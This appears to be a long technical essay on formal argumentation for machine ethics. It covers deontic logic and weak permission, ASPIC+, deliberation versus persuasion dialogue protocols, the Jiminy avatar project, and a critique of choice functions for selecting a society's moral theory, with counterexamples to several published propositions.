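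The ranking also settles less than it seems to, because it compares only last rules. The weakest part of W is arguably n2, since angry people say such things without meaning them. Suppose the client laughed as he spoke, and another constitutive norm says that a joke does not count as a threat. The resulting argument J and T attack each other, and J also attacks W through T. Even with n3 ranked above n1, the grounded extension now contains neither duty, and the preferred extensions are {T, W} and {J, C}. Liao and colleagues call a clash between institutional facts a normative conflict, to distinguish it from a moral dilemma. OpenAI's decision about the Canadian account depended on a step of this kind, deciding whether the case met the company's threshold.

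### When nothing forbids it

The permission in the counsellor's example is strong, meaning that it comes from an explicit norm. A weak permission exists when there is no obligation to the contrary. Weak permission matters in practice because nobody writes down everything that is allowed. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) analyses both notions across a family of logics.

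Weak permission behaves oddly when duties conflict. In the first row of the table, the system derives neither a duty for the counsellor to disclose nor a duty not to. By definition, then, she should have weak permission to do either. But Governatori (2024) proves in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* that grounded semantics cannot deliver this result. In the example, C attacks the argument that disclosure is weakly permitted. C is not in the grounded extension, but no accepted argument defeats it, so C remains undecided, which leaves the permission undecided too.

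Stable semantics, which requires each extension to attack every argument outside it, does no better if one accepts only what holds in all extensions. One extension contains C and therefore no permission to disclose, and the other contains W and therefore no permission to stay silent, so neither permission is accepted.

In response, *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) introduces a new semantics that supports weak permission in such conflicts. It is less clear whether this is desirable. A counsellor with two unresolved duties will break one of them whatever she does, and "you may do either" understates her difficulty. A machine that must act soon can at least use that answer, but it should also report that the permission came from an unresolved conflict.

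*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (2026) starts from weights rather than rules. Options compete in pairs, and an option is permissible only if no other option beats it. The paper uses the philosopher Tucker's distinction between requiring weight, which counts towards making an option obligatory, and justifying weight, which counts towards making it permissible. The client's remark might have enough justifying weight to make disclosure permissible but too little requiring weight to make silence wrong. This gives the same verdict as n4, but the permission comes from the strength of a reason and nobody has to enact it.

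### Where the priority is applied

Comparing last rules is only one method, and other methods can give the opposite advice. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) studies three procedures for drawing conclusions from ranked norms. One, called Greedy, repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition is met, unless the result would be inconsistent.

Suppose the weakest of three norms is to turn on the heat, a stronger one is to keep the window closed, and the strongest is that if you turn on the heat, you should open the window. Greedy cannot start with the strongest norm because its condition is not yet met. It first applies the norm to keep the window closed, then the norm to turn on the heat, and skips the strongest norm because opening the window would contradict the first norm it applied. With the method of Governatori and colleagues, the argument for opening the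 window ends in the strongest norm, so it defeats the argument for keeping the window closed, and the result is to turn on the heat and open the window.

Greedy looks worse here because following it breaks the strongest norm. But it is also defensible, because the case for opening the window depends on the weakest of the three norms. So parties can agree on a ranking and still disagree about what it implies.

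### ASPIC+, defeasible deontic logic and input/output logic

ASPIC+ is a general framework for building arguments. Governatori and colleagues use a simplified version of it, as do Liao and colleagues. According to *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016), it accommodates many logics and preference relations. It distinguishes strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible ones, and axioms from ordinary premises, which people can dispute. It also gives rules names, so an argument can deny that a rule applies without asserting the opposite of the rule's conclusion. The teenager in the smart home needs this feature because he claims that nobody may infer illegality from medical smoking, which is weaker than claiming that medical smoking is legal.

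How much computation ASPIC+ needs depends on the logic inside it and on the choice of extension. The number of arguments alone can be a problem. A chain of twenty steps with two alternative rules at each step produces 2²⁰, or more than a million, arguments for the final conclusion. Once the graph is built, the grounded extension is quick to compute, but preferred extensions take much more work in the worst case. Liao and colleagues still use preferred extensions in their main example, because the grounded extension can easily contain no recommendation.

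Defeasible deontic logic derives obligations without building whole arguments. It looks for an applicable rule that supports the obligation, then checks every rule for the opposite. Each opposing rule must be inapplicable or weaker than some applicable supporting rule. Michael Maher proved that the propositional form of defeasible logic, without deontic operators, has linear complexity, a result listed in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012). Doubling the rules roughly doubles the computation, which suits a small household device. The logic can also treat failure to derive an obligation as enough for weak permission, so it lets the counsellor do either when her rules are unranked. But it produces only one cautious set of conclusions, whereas preferred extensions would set out both sides of her dilemma.

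Input/output logic grew out of Makinson's view of norms. A norm is a pair (a, x), read as "given a, x is obligatory". The system takes facts as input and returns obligations as output, keeping the two separate. Makinson and van der Torre defined seven basic versions, which differ in the inferences they allow. Some allow reasoning by cases: if radios are forbidden in the park and in the classroom, and you are in one of the two, the system concludes that radios are forbidden where you are. Another option is deontic detachment. A designer can thus choose individually among the principles that caused trouble in Chisholm's paradox, whereas SDL includes them together.

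Input/output logic also handles compound statements with "and", "or" and "not", whereas the other two approaches often allow only simple facts and their negations. This takes a lot of computation, because the system has to work out what follows in classical logic from the facts and from the obligations. Its problems are therefore at least as hard as testing whether one propositional formula follows from another, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Liao and colleagues exclude reasoning by cases partly to avoid this complexity.

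The approaches are converging. *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (2022) is the first to characterize a large class of input/output logics, including all the original ones, in terms of arguments. Van Berkel et al. use such a calculus for dialogues that explain obligations by contrast, as when someone asks why the counsellor should disclose rather than stay silent. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) combines conditional norms with defaults about the facts that trigger them. In the counsellor's case, "people who say such things usually mean them" would be a default about the world, separate from the norm about threats. The 2025 logic also allows permissions whose conditions are themselves deontic, so a duty to warn the brother could trigger a permission to look up his address. Liao and colleagues admit that their language cannot express such links, but consider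 the cases that need them rare.

### Conditions for a sound system

A formalism can follow all its own definitions and still give absurd output. Caminada and Amgoud (2007) proposed conditions to prevent this, known as rationality postulates. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) lists four that a set of accepted arguments should meet:

- If it contains an argument, it contains all of that argument's subarguments.
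- Its conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- Its conclusions are consistent.
- Its conclusions remain consistent after one adds everything that follows by strict rules.

The first condition prevents a system from accepting W, that the counsellor ought to disclose the threat, without accepting T, that there was a threat. The last is the hardest to meet, because conflicts can involve more than two conclusions. Suppose the counsellor ought to visit one client tonight and ought to visit another, but under a strict rule she cannot do both. Any two of these three statements are consistent, so a system that checks only for pairs of opposites would accept all of them. ASPIC+ handles this by allowing strict rules to be applied backwards. From the second visit and the rule, we can build an argument against the first visit, and the conflict becomes an ordinary attack.

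ASPIC+ guarantees all four conditions if the theory is well-defined and the preference among arguments is "reasonable". A well-defined theory has, among other things, consistent axioms and strict rules that work backwards in the way just described. Roughly, under a reasonable preference, adding only strict steps to an argument does not make it stronger or weaker.

Liao and colleagues prove that their system satisfies the postulates, with permissions left out of the consistency condition. The exclusion makes sense because leaving a door open and leaving it closed can both be permitted. They still show that the accepted obligations are consistent with each accepted permission individually.

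Their guarantee about obligations is weaker than it sounds. The system has no strict rules, so the conditions on them hold trivially, and it counts a set of conclusions as consistent if no two of them are contraries. Suppose the counsellor has two hours left and three urgent duties that take an hour each. Any two of the duties are compatible, so the system would find no dilemma and recommend all three, even though there is only time for two.

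## The rules of a deliberation dialogue

A Dung graph contains all the arguments at once and doesn't record who made them or in what order. In a dialogue, somebody has to speak first, an argument that nobody mentions has no effect, and a party who has just said one thing may not be free to say the opposite. Researchers call the rules that govern this a protocol.

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, divide the rules into five kinds:

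- Commencement rules fix how a dialogue starts.
- Locution rules list the permitted moves, such as asserting a claim, questioning it or justifying it.
- Combination rules fix when a move is allowed or required. One such rule might stop a party from asserting p and later not-p without first withdrawing p.
- Commitment rules determine which moves bind the speaker, and to what.
- Termination rules fix when the dialogue ends, and sometimes who has won.

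Many protocols also fix whose turn it is. Each party's commitments go into a commitment store, a public list that the party builds up by speaking. The philosopher Charles Hamblin used this idea around 1970 to study fallacies. A mother who does not believe that her son's smoking is medical may still accept the claim for the sake of the discussion, and the others can then hold her to it until she retracts it.

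Prakken recounts that researchers in AI and law took up dialogue systems when they realised that legal reasoning has to follow fair and effective procedure as well as logic. The same is true of moral dialogue, since a party who had no chance to speak has grounds for complaint even if the verdict was right.

### Argument games

The simplest exchange of this kind is an argument game, in which two players establish whether a given argument is accepted. The proponent puts the argument forward, the opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks the opponent's argument, and so on until one player has no move left and loses. The argument is accepted if the proponent has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the opponent plays.

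In the smart home example, A is the argument for calling the police, B is the argument that the smoking is medical, and C is the argument that someone observed it to be recreational. The proponent plays A, the opponent plays B, and the proponent plays C. Nothing attacks C, so the proponent wins, and A is indeed in the grounded extension.

Much of the difference between the cautious standard, the grounded extension, and the bolder one, membership in some preferred extension, lies in which player may repeat an argument. Suppose that B also attacks C, because the teenager disputes the observation. In the game for the grounded extension, the opponent can play B again after A, B and C. The proponent may not repeat an argument, so he cannot answer with C and loses. In the game that tests whether A belongs to some preferred extension, the proponent may repeat arguments, provided his arguments do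 not conflict with one another, but the opponent may not. The opponent therefore has no reply to C, and A is accepted.

Argument games are a way of computing and explaining a result. Both players choose from the same fixed graph of arguments, so the outcome is settled before they start and neither can learn anything. In ordinary disputes, people concede points and retract claims, which argument games do not allow. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, for example, Paul and Olga argue about whether Paul's car is safe. Paul concedes that the newspapers say what Olga claims, but replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then points to the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim. Real parties also bring arguments that the others have not heard, so the graph grows while they talk.

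### Deliberation and persuasion

The right protocol depends on what the parties are trying to do. In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue:

- Information-seeking: one party wants an answer that another party has.
- Inquiry: nobody knows the answer to a factual question, and everyone works on it together.
- Persuasion: a party who holds a claim tries to get others to accept it.
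- Negotiation: the parties divide something scarce.
- Deliberation: the parties decide what to do.
- Eristic dialogue: the parties quarrel, perhaps to vent grievances.

Walton, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, reproduce a key for telling types of dialogue apart. If there is a conflict, the parties may want to resolve it (persuasion), merely settle it (negotiation), or do neither (eristic dialogue). If there is no conflict but a common problem, the dialogue is an inquiry when the problem is theoretical and a deliberation when it is practical. If there is neither, the dialogue is information-seeking. The key is awkward for moral disputes. A family that disagrees about calling the police has a conflict, but it also has a practical problem, because it has to do something. Since the key's first test is whether there is a conflict, it would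 classify the family's discussion as persuasion, negotiation or eristic dialogue, and never as deliberation.

Persuasion and deliberation are easy to confuse because both can be about what to do and both use the same moves. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* gives two versions of a conversation in which three academics at a conference choose a restaurant. Their tastes are the same in both versions. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food as cheaply as possible, and Jane wants food that is good and healthy. In the persuasion version, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and has to show that it meets George's and Jane's criteria. George gives in when he learns that it costs no more than the Italian restaurant, even with the taxi fare, and Jane is satisfied that Thai food is healthy.

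In the deliberation version, no proposal belongs to one person. The three mention features they would be happy for the group to consider, and a feature enters the group's rule once somebody else endorses it. Their final rule requires good food, atmosphere and wine without a taxi ride, and they go to the Italian restaurant. Nobody had listed atmosphere or wine at the start. The same people with the same tastes therefore choose different restaurants depending on the type of dialogue.

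Mistaking deliberation for persuasion can therefore do damage. Suppose Jane complains during a deliberation that the fast-food place lacks atmosphere. She is only suggesting that atmosphere should count. If Harry treats the conversation as persuasion, he will think she requires atmosphere and expect her to reject every restaurant without it. Another participant might act as though everyone else had to convince him, and so turn his own preferences into the group's rule.

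The opposite shift, from persuasion to deliberation, is at least as worrying in moral matters. Suppose a company wants a customer's consent to record conversations in her home. The company has to persuade her, and she may refuse by her own criteria. If it fails to meet them and then suggests finding "what works best for all of us", it has moved to deliberation, where it no longer has a burden of proof and has an equal share in a decision that was hers.

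Walton and colleagues discuss an old textbook fallacy of this sort. A speaker claims that the United States was in the right in the Mexican War, and adds that questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the enemy. The dispute is about whether the war was just, and the bad effects of questioning that are irrelevant to the answer. Whether it is prudent to question the war is a separate issue, which people could fairly deliberate about.

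### The eight stages

*The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007) sets out a protocol specifically for deliberation. The parties open with a governing question about what to do. They inform one another about goals, constraints, facts and perspectives (criteria such as cost or privacy). Then they propose actions, consider them from these perspectives, revise them, recommend one, confirm it and close. The earlier paper by Hitchcock and colleagues has the same eight stages and specifies how each move affects the commitment stores.

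Suppose a patient lives at home with a robot that dispenses his heart medicine. He, his daughter and his nurse have to decide what the robot should do when he refuses a dose.

| Stage | Moves | Commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The nurse raises the question. The patient and the daughter join. | None |
| Inform | The daughter asserts the goal of keeping him healthy. The patient asserts privacy as a perspective. The nurse asserts that one missed dose is dangerous. | Daughter: the goal of health. Patient: privacy as a perspective. Nurse: one missed dose is dangerous. |
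| Propose | The daughter proposes that the robot tell her at once. The patient proposes that it tell nobody. | Unchanged, because proposing commits nobody |
| Consider | The patient asserts that telling his daughter is bad for his privacy. She asserts that telling nobody is bad for his health. He states that he prefers telling nobody, and asks the nurse to justify her claim. | The patient adds his evaluation and his preference. The daughter adds her evaluation. |
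| Revise | The nurse checks, retracts her claim and asserts that two missed doses in a row are dangerous. The patient proposes that the robot tell the nurse after two missed doses. | The nurse's new claim replaces her old one. The others' stores are unchanged. |
| Recommend | The patient moves that they adopt his new proposal. The other two assert it. | All three add this action. |
| Confirm | All three assert the action again. | Unchanged |
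| Close | The nurse withdraws, then the daughter. | Unchanged |

The parties need not go through the stages in this order. They have to inform one another before they propose anything, and propose something before they consider, revise or recommend. Otherwise they can return to earlier stages as often as they like until everybody has confirmed a recommendation. The dialogue must then close, and anyone who changes their mind has to start a new one.

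One rule is that nobody can state a preference between two options until someone has evaluated both, so there is always something to contest. Another is that when the patient questions the nurse's claim, she must either retract it or try to persuade him of it. Deliberation can therefore include persuasion about particular claims.

Participants in a deliberation dialogue can adopt an option that none of them had in mind at the start. Hitchcock and colleagues take this feature from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who described how people modify a proposal in response to an objection. In his example, critics of a law permitting euthanasia object that malicious relatives could abuse it, and its supporters add the requirement that the patient be of sound mind and have consented in advance. Sometimes no participant could have made the case for the best option alone, because the relevant information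 was spread among them. Many designers of software agents let an agent say only what it can already support by itself, and Hitchcock and colleagues point out that under such a rule nobody might ever propose the best option.

The model also requires unanimity, which its designers adopted for simplicity, leaving majority voting for later work. Silence counts as withholding support, so the daughter could have blocked the recommendation by saying nothing. If the parties never agree, they can only leave, and the robot does whatever its maker programmed it to do by default. This gives an advantage to anyone who likes the default, even though unanimity looks like the fairest rule.

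A more serious gap for moral purposes is that the parties have no way to argue about how much privacy should count against health. Hitchcock and colleagues still want to model disputes over the relevance and importance of perspectives. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* gives a partial answer: if one participant can defend the claim that a criterion is essential, the group has to adopt it. For example, when one diner has a train to catch, everybody eats somewhere with quick service, or they do not eat together. The patient could likewise claim that his consent is essential. This would protect him from being outweighed, but it invites every party to call its preferences essential, and the group still has to judge which of those claims succeed.

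### Who may speak and what counts as agreement

The eight-stage model lets any number of people speak at almost any time. People can cope with that freedom, but software agents also need a strategy for choosing among the permitted moves.

Elizabeth Black and Katie Atkinson designed a much tighter protocol. *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* (Black and Bentley, 2011) describes it together with a strategy. The protocol has exactly two agents, who share a goal and take turns making one move each. An agent can assert an argument for an action, assert an argument against one, agree to an action, or pass. No argument may be asserted twice. The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and it fails when they pass in consecutive moves.

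Each argument cites a value that an action would promote or demote, and each agent has its own ranking of values. An agent finds an action agreeable if, given that ranking, some argument for the action withstands the attacks the agent knows of. Its strategy is to agree to such an action if the protocol allows it. Otherwise, it argues for an action it finds agreeable or, if it can't, against one it doesn't find agreeable. It passes only when it can do none of these.

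If both agents follow this strategy, a successful dialogue ends with an action that each finds agreeable given the arguments it knows at that point. Agreeing reveals no new argument, so the first agent to agree has no reason to change its mind before the second one agrees. However, either agent might reject the action if it knew everything the other knows.

Some designs for larger groups require every agent to accept a mutual goal on joining, and anyone who supports a proposal must show how it would achieve that goal. This keeps the discussion relevant, but moral opponents may not share a goal. The patient and his daughter both want him to be well. It is harder to name a goal that a teenager and the police share and that is specific enough to rule out some proposals.

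The test for agreement can also depend on the type of dialogue. Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon built software that shows the two restaurant conversations side by side, described in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*. Their persuasion dialogue ends only when everyone is committed to the persuader's option. Their deliberation ends when everyone accepts the same option and that option follows from the agreed rule and the public commitments, without counting private preferences. The deliberation test is stricter than Black and Atkinson's because the parties must share a reason as well as a conclusion.

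Writing the program also exposed a mistake in the published rules. Opponents in the persuasion dialogue, and everyone in the deliberation, could make claims only about options they found acceptable, so nobody could object to a bad one. In a moral dialogue, this rule would have silenced dissenters. Kirchev and colleagues fixed the mistake by adding a "counterclaim" move. However, the software runs predefined sequences of moves, so it does not show that agents choosing their own moves would reach agreement.

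### Does exchanging arguments help?

Black and Bentley tested the two-agent protocol by simulation. They varied the number of possible actions and the number of values, each from 2 to 10 in steps of two. They also varied the number of arguments, from 2 up to a maximum of one for and one against for each action-value pair, or 200 arguments with ten actions and ten values. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for about 1.8 million runs in all. In every run, each agent received a random half of the arguments and a random ranking of the values.

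They compared the dialogue with a method they call consensus forming, in which the agents exchange no arguments. Each agent lists the actions it finds agreeable at the start, and the method succeeds if at least one action is on both lists.

Black and Bentley scored each outcome by whether the agents would find it agreeable if they knew all the arguments. An action scored 3 if both agents would find it agreeable, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would. Failure to agree scored 0.

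Consensus forming failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded. Whenever consensus forming succeeded, so did the dialogue. Consensus forming produced the better outcome in less than 3% of runs. When there were only two actions to choose from, though, the methods tied more often than the dialogue won, so the dialogue's extra computation may not be worthwhile for a yes-or-no question. Dialogue length grew exponentially with the number of arguments, though more slowly when there were many values.

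Agents can agree on a bad decision. When the agents together held more than about 80% of all possible arguments (95% if there were only two values), a successful outcome under either method was likely to be one that neither would have accepted with full information. In the dialogue, this is plausibly because the agents stop as soon as they agree, before they have raised their remaining objections. A moral dialogue may therefore need a rule that keeps the discussion open for a while after the first agreement.

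The comparison favours dialogue in some ways. The agents started with no arguments in common, so they had a lot to learn from each other. If consensus forming found several actions, Black and Bentley gave it the score of the worst one. They also doubt that randomly generated scenarios resemble real ones, in which arguments against an action may be rarer than arguments for it. They left comparisons with voting and other social choice methods for later. Their study is good evidence that two cooperative agents do better by sharing arguments than by keeping them to themselves. It provides little evidence on whether dialogue beats a vote, and none on whether the chosen action is right, because two agents with terrible values can score 3.

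### The Dialogue Jiminy

In the Jiminy system of Liao and colleagues, the avatars do not take turns or make moves. According to the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, a successor project, Dialogue Jiminy, runs from 2025 to 2028. It will use persuasion dialogues between avatars to resolve machines' moral dilemmas, and each avatar will have full control over how it uses its stakeholder's norms.

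The work plan on the University of Luxembourg's *Organization* page describes the change as replacing "argumentation as inference with argumentation as dialogue". The team will design a language and a protocol for the avatars and study the avatars' strategies. It also plans to use language technology to turn people's informal norms into formal rules and to explain the resulting decisions in plain English. The case studies involve autonomous cars and food recommender systems. In April 2026 the university's *Publications* page listed only the 2023 paper on the earlier Jiminy, so readers have to judge the choice of persuasion from the plan.

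There is a good case that the avatars' dialogue is not deliberation. The avatars begin with opposed norms, which only their stakeholders can change, so they are hardly undecided in the way that deliberation requires. They also only advise the machine and do not make the decision. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* classifies online debates about whether colleges should ban fraternities as persuasion because the debaters have no power to ban anything. Deliberation would also require the avatars to share what they know, which a manufacturer's avatar may not want to do. Hitchcock and colleagues would classify a discussion among parties unwilling to share information as negotiation.

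But in persuasion, the party being persuaded decides by its own criteria, and it is unclear who that would be. If the avatars have to persuade one another, each can insist on its own norms and the dilemma remains. If they have to persuade the machine, it needs its own criteria, and whoever writes those largely controls the decision, which the Jiminy design was meant to avoid.

A persuader may also withhold facts that would hurt its case and rely on its opponents to find them. This works reasonably well in court when both sides have competent lawyers, but in the smart home, the manufacturer could probably afford a much better strategist than the teenager. And a dialogue that only tests options already proposed would not produce a compromise like the one about the two missed doses.

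The eight-stage model suggests a better arrangement, in which persuasion takes place within deliberation. The avatars could argue competitively about whether the smoking was medical, or whether a norm applies, and then work together to find an action that all of them can accept. The published plan does not rule this out. The stakeholders would first have to decide how far their avatars may compromise.

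## Choosing a society's moral theory by dialogue

In the eight-stage deliberation protocol, the parties talk until they all agree. Governatori and colleagues do not require agreement, because a fixed choice function picks one of the moral theories that their agents propose in each round.

### From rules to utilities

A moral theory in this framework is a pair T = (R, ≻), where R is a set of rules and ≻ specifies which rule prevails when two conflict. The rules yield arguments, and the theory's conclusions are those of the arguments in its grounded extension. The pair leaves out the facts of the situation, but the conclusions also depend on them. For example, a theory yields no conclusions about taxpayers unless somebody has an income.

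The ranking matters as much as the rules. Suppose a man has evaded tax for the first time, and a theory contains two rules about him:

- r1: Tax evaders go to prison.
- r2: First offenders do not go to prison.

The same rules give three different moral theories, depending on how r1 and r2 are ranked. He goes to prison if r1 ranks above r2, but not if r2 ranks above r1. With no ranking, the theory has no conclusion about prison.

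Governatori and colleagues sketch two ways to value a theory. One starts from the rules. Each rule has a value for each agent, namely the utility that compliance with it produces, and the rule counts only if some accepted argument uses it. Agent i's utility is then

Uᵢ(T) = Σ V(i, r, T), summed over all rules r in R,

where V(i, r, T) is 0 for any rule that no accepted argument uses. If r1 is worth −3 to the evader and r2 is worth 2, these rules contribute −3 to his utility under the first ranking, 2 under the opposite one, and 0 if there is no ranking.

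The other way is to value the conclusions. A function λ(i, l, E(T)) gives the value to agent i of the conclusion l, given the whole set of conclusions E(T), so a food subsidy can be worth less to someone who also gets free school meals. The two methods can disagree. If two rules lead to the conclusion that the poor receive a subsidy, a simple valuation of rules counts the subsidy twice, while a valuation of conclusions counts it once.

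Neither method handles deterrence well. A severe penalty works best when nobody evades tax, but then no accepted argument uses the penalty rule, so the rule adds nothing to the theory's utility. Its benefit would have to be included in the value of another rule, such as the rule that people must pay. Governatori and colleagues leave the details for later work and do not commit to any particular theory of utility.

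Either way, a theory for n agents has n + 1 utilities, the first for the group as a whole and the rest for the individuals. The group's utility may be the sum of the individual utilities. It may also come from a separate valuation of the rules for society, in which case it need not reflect how the individuals fare.

### Rounds and choice functions

A dialogue begins with an arbitrary initial theory. In each round, the agents propose a set of theories, and the choice function selects one of them as the current theory. The current theory can be selected in the next round only if it is among the proposals. The dialogue ends when no agent proposes a theory.

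Governatori and colleagues give no general test for whether a choice function is moral. They define four, each based on an established ethical or rational criterion:

- The impartial choice draws a theory at random, with equal probabilities.
- The utility-maximising choice selects a theory with the highest total utility.
- The Pareto choice selects a Pareto optimal theory, meaning that no other proposal is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
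- The maximin choice selects a theory under which the worst-off agent fares best.

Their example is a society of three agents. Agent 1 has a high salary, agent 2 has a high income because he evades tax, and agent 3 has a low income. T0 is the initial theory, and the agents propose the other three theories.

| Theory | Total | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: the existing rules | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
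| T1: slightly higher taxes on the upper classes, severe punishment for evasion, subsidies for the lower classes | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| T2: the same taxes and subsidies as a package with shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T3: an amnesty for tax evasion | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The utility-maximising choice is T1. The maximin choice is T2, because its lowest individual utility is 2, compared with 0 for T1 and 1 for T3.

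Under T1, the worst-off agent is the tax evader, because he is punished. The maximin choice therefore rejects T1, even though it would raise the poor agent's utility from 1 to 6. Rawls, whose theory inspired this choice function, was comparing social positions, such as that of an unskilled labourer. The framework cannot distinguish an agent who is badly off because of his social position from one who is badly off because he is punished, since its utilities measure only how well each agent fares.

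Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto choice is T3, but under their own definition all three proposals are Pareto optimal, so a Pareto choice function could return any of them. T1 is the best proposal for agent 3 and T3 is the best for agents 1 and 2, so neither Pareto-dominates the other. T2 is better than T1 for agent 2 and better than T3 for agent 3, so neither of them dominates T2.

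T3 does have a special property, which is that it is the only Pareto improvement on T0. Nobody does worse under T3 than under T0, and agent 2 does better, whereas T1 and T2 each cost agent 1 something. So the paper defines the choice by comparing the proposals with one another, but the answer in the example comes from comparing them with the existing rules. (The formal definitions of Pareto improvement and maximin improvement also have their inequalities printed the wrong way round, though the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

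With the impartial choice, each proposal has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. This treats proposals equally, but not necessarily the people who make them. If the tax evader submitted five versions of his amnesty alongside T1 and T2, one of the five would win with probability 5/7. The definition also allows drawing from a subset of the proposals, which is useful for breaking ties, for example among several theories with the highest total. But it does not limit which subset to use, so the choice of any theory could count as impartial if the subset contained only that theory.

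A random draw is also unlike the veil of ignorance. Rawls's parties do not know who they are, but they still compare the alternatives and choose the one that best advances their interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to reproduce Rawls's justification for maximin.

### Which guarantees hold

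Six of the paper's nine propositions are about when the final theory is optimal among all the theories that anyone proposed during the dialogue. The other three say only that a theory is optimal in a set if and only if the set contains no improvement on it. For the final theory to be optimal, the main condition is that the current theory is always among the proposals. (This can only apply to the rounds before the last one, since a dialogue ends when there are no proposals.)

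For the utility-maximising choice, having the current theory compete in every round is enough to ensure that the final total is at least as high as that of any theory proposed along the way, because the total can never fall from one round to the next. Without this condition, T1 could win one round with a total of 8 and T2 could win the next with 6, because nobody proposed T1 again. The same reasoning works for maximin, with the lowest individual utility in place of the total.

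Proposition 4 makes the same claim about the Pareto choice, and it is false. The following counterexample is not in the paper but uses only its definitions. It has two agents, with their utilities in brackets.

1. The current theory is S (1, 1). The proposals are S, A (4, 2) and B (2, 4). A and B are both Pareto optimal, and the choice function selects B.
2. The proposals are B and C (3, 1). C is better for the first agent and B for the second, so both are Pareto optimal. The choice function selects C.
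3. Nobody proposes anything, and the dialogue ends with C.

Both agents would have been better off under A, which lost in the first round and was not considered again. A dialogue can even start from A, move to B and then to C, follow the Pareto choice function at every step, and leave both agents with less than they had at the start.

The proof that works for totals fails here because Pareto comparisons leave some pairs of theories unranked. A beats C, although B neither beats nor loses to either of them. This cannot happen with totals, because if B's total is at least as high as A's and C's is at least as high as B's, then C's is at least as high as A's.

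One repair is to change the current theory only when the new one is a Pareto improvement on it. The new theory must still be Pareto optimal among that round's proposals. No theory proposed in any round can then be a Pareto improvement on the final theory. Suppose some theory X were, and let Y be the theory that won the round in which X was proposed. Every later change was a Pareto improvement, so nobody is worse off under the final theory than under Y. X would then be a Pareto improvement on Y as well, which contradicts Y being Pareto optimal among that round's proposals. In the counterexample, the agents would stay with B, because moving to C would leave the second agent three units worse off.

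The repaired rule strongly favors whatever arrangement already exists. In the tax example it selects the amnesty, and the society then stays there because T1 and T2 would each make someone worse off. The poor agent ends with 1, as she began. In a slave society the rule would block abolition unless somebody compensated the owners. Rawls objected to agreements of this kind. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his argument that historical advantages and accidents of the past should not affect an agreement on the principles for a society's basic structure. The initial theory is arbitrary by definition, so it is hard to see why it should give anyone a veto.

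The order of proposals also affects the outcome. Suppose the first agent in the counterexample proposes C before anyone has thought of A or B. C is a Pareto improvement on S, so the society adopts it. A is a Pareto improvement on C, but B is not, because it would lower the first agent's utility from 3 to 2. He ends up with a utility of 4 under A, when he might have ended up with 2 under B if C had not been adopted first.

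Another repair is to keep every earlier proposal eligible. The final choice is then among everything anyone has proposed, so its result is Pareto optimal by definition, and the initial theory has no special protection. This seems the better repair for a moral dialogue, but it often settles little. In the tax example, T1, T2 and T3 all remain eligible, and some other rule has to decide among them.

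Proposition 6 also needs correcting. It adds to Proposition 4 that if at least one step was a Pareto improvement, the final theory has a higher total than the initial one. It fails for the same reason as Proposition 4, and the added claim is false too. A dialogue can go from (3, 3) to (3, 4), which is a Pareto improvement, and then to (5, 0), which the Pareto choice permits. The final total is 5, lower than the initial 6.

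Proposition 9 is a similar claim about maximin, that if some step raised the lowest utility, the final theory has a higher total than the initial one. The paper's own example is a counterexample. If the dialogue starts from T3 and an agent proposes T2, the lowest utility rises from 1 to 2, so maximin selects T2, but the total falls from 7 to 6. The worst-off agent under the final theory does fare better than the worst-off agent did at the start. The error probably came from Proposition 3, where Governatori and colleagues correctly make the claim about totals for the utility-maximising choice.

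Even when maximin works as intended, it can select a theory that is worse for someone and better for nobody. T0 and T3 both have a lowest utility of 1. If they were the only proposals, a maximin choice function could keep T0, although T3 gives agent 2 two more units and leaves nobody worse off. According to *Original Position Arguments*, the economist Amartya Sen raised this problem against Rawls's principle in 1970. The usual remedy is a lexical version of maximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off people, then the third worst-off, and so on. It selects T3 because the second worst-off agent has 3 under T3 but only 1 under T0.

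### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The framework draws everyone's utilities from the same ordered set of values, so a 2 for agent 1 is exactly as good as a 2 for agent 3. This assumption is easy to overlook because the table contains only small whole numbers, but it would need to be justified if the agents' utilities came from separate sources.

Suppose someone measured agent 3's welfare in units a third as large, which triples all her numbers. Nothing has changed in her life, and she ranks the theories as she did before. But the lowest utility under T3 is now 3 while under T2 it is still 2, so the maximin choice moves from T2 to T3. Other changes of scale have other effects:

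| Change | Highest total | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| None | T1 | T2 |
| Triple agent 3's utilities | T1 | T3 |
| Double agent 2's utilities | T3 | T2 |
| Add 2 to each of agent 3's utilities | T1 | T3 |
| Rescale everyone, so that 0 is each agent's worst and 1 each agent's best of the four theories | T3 | All tied |

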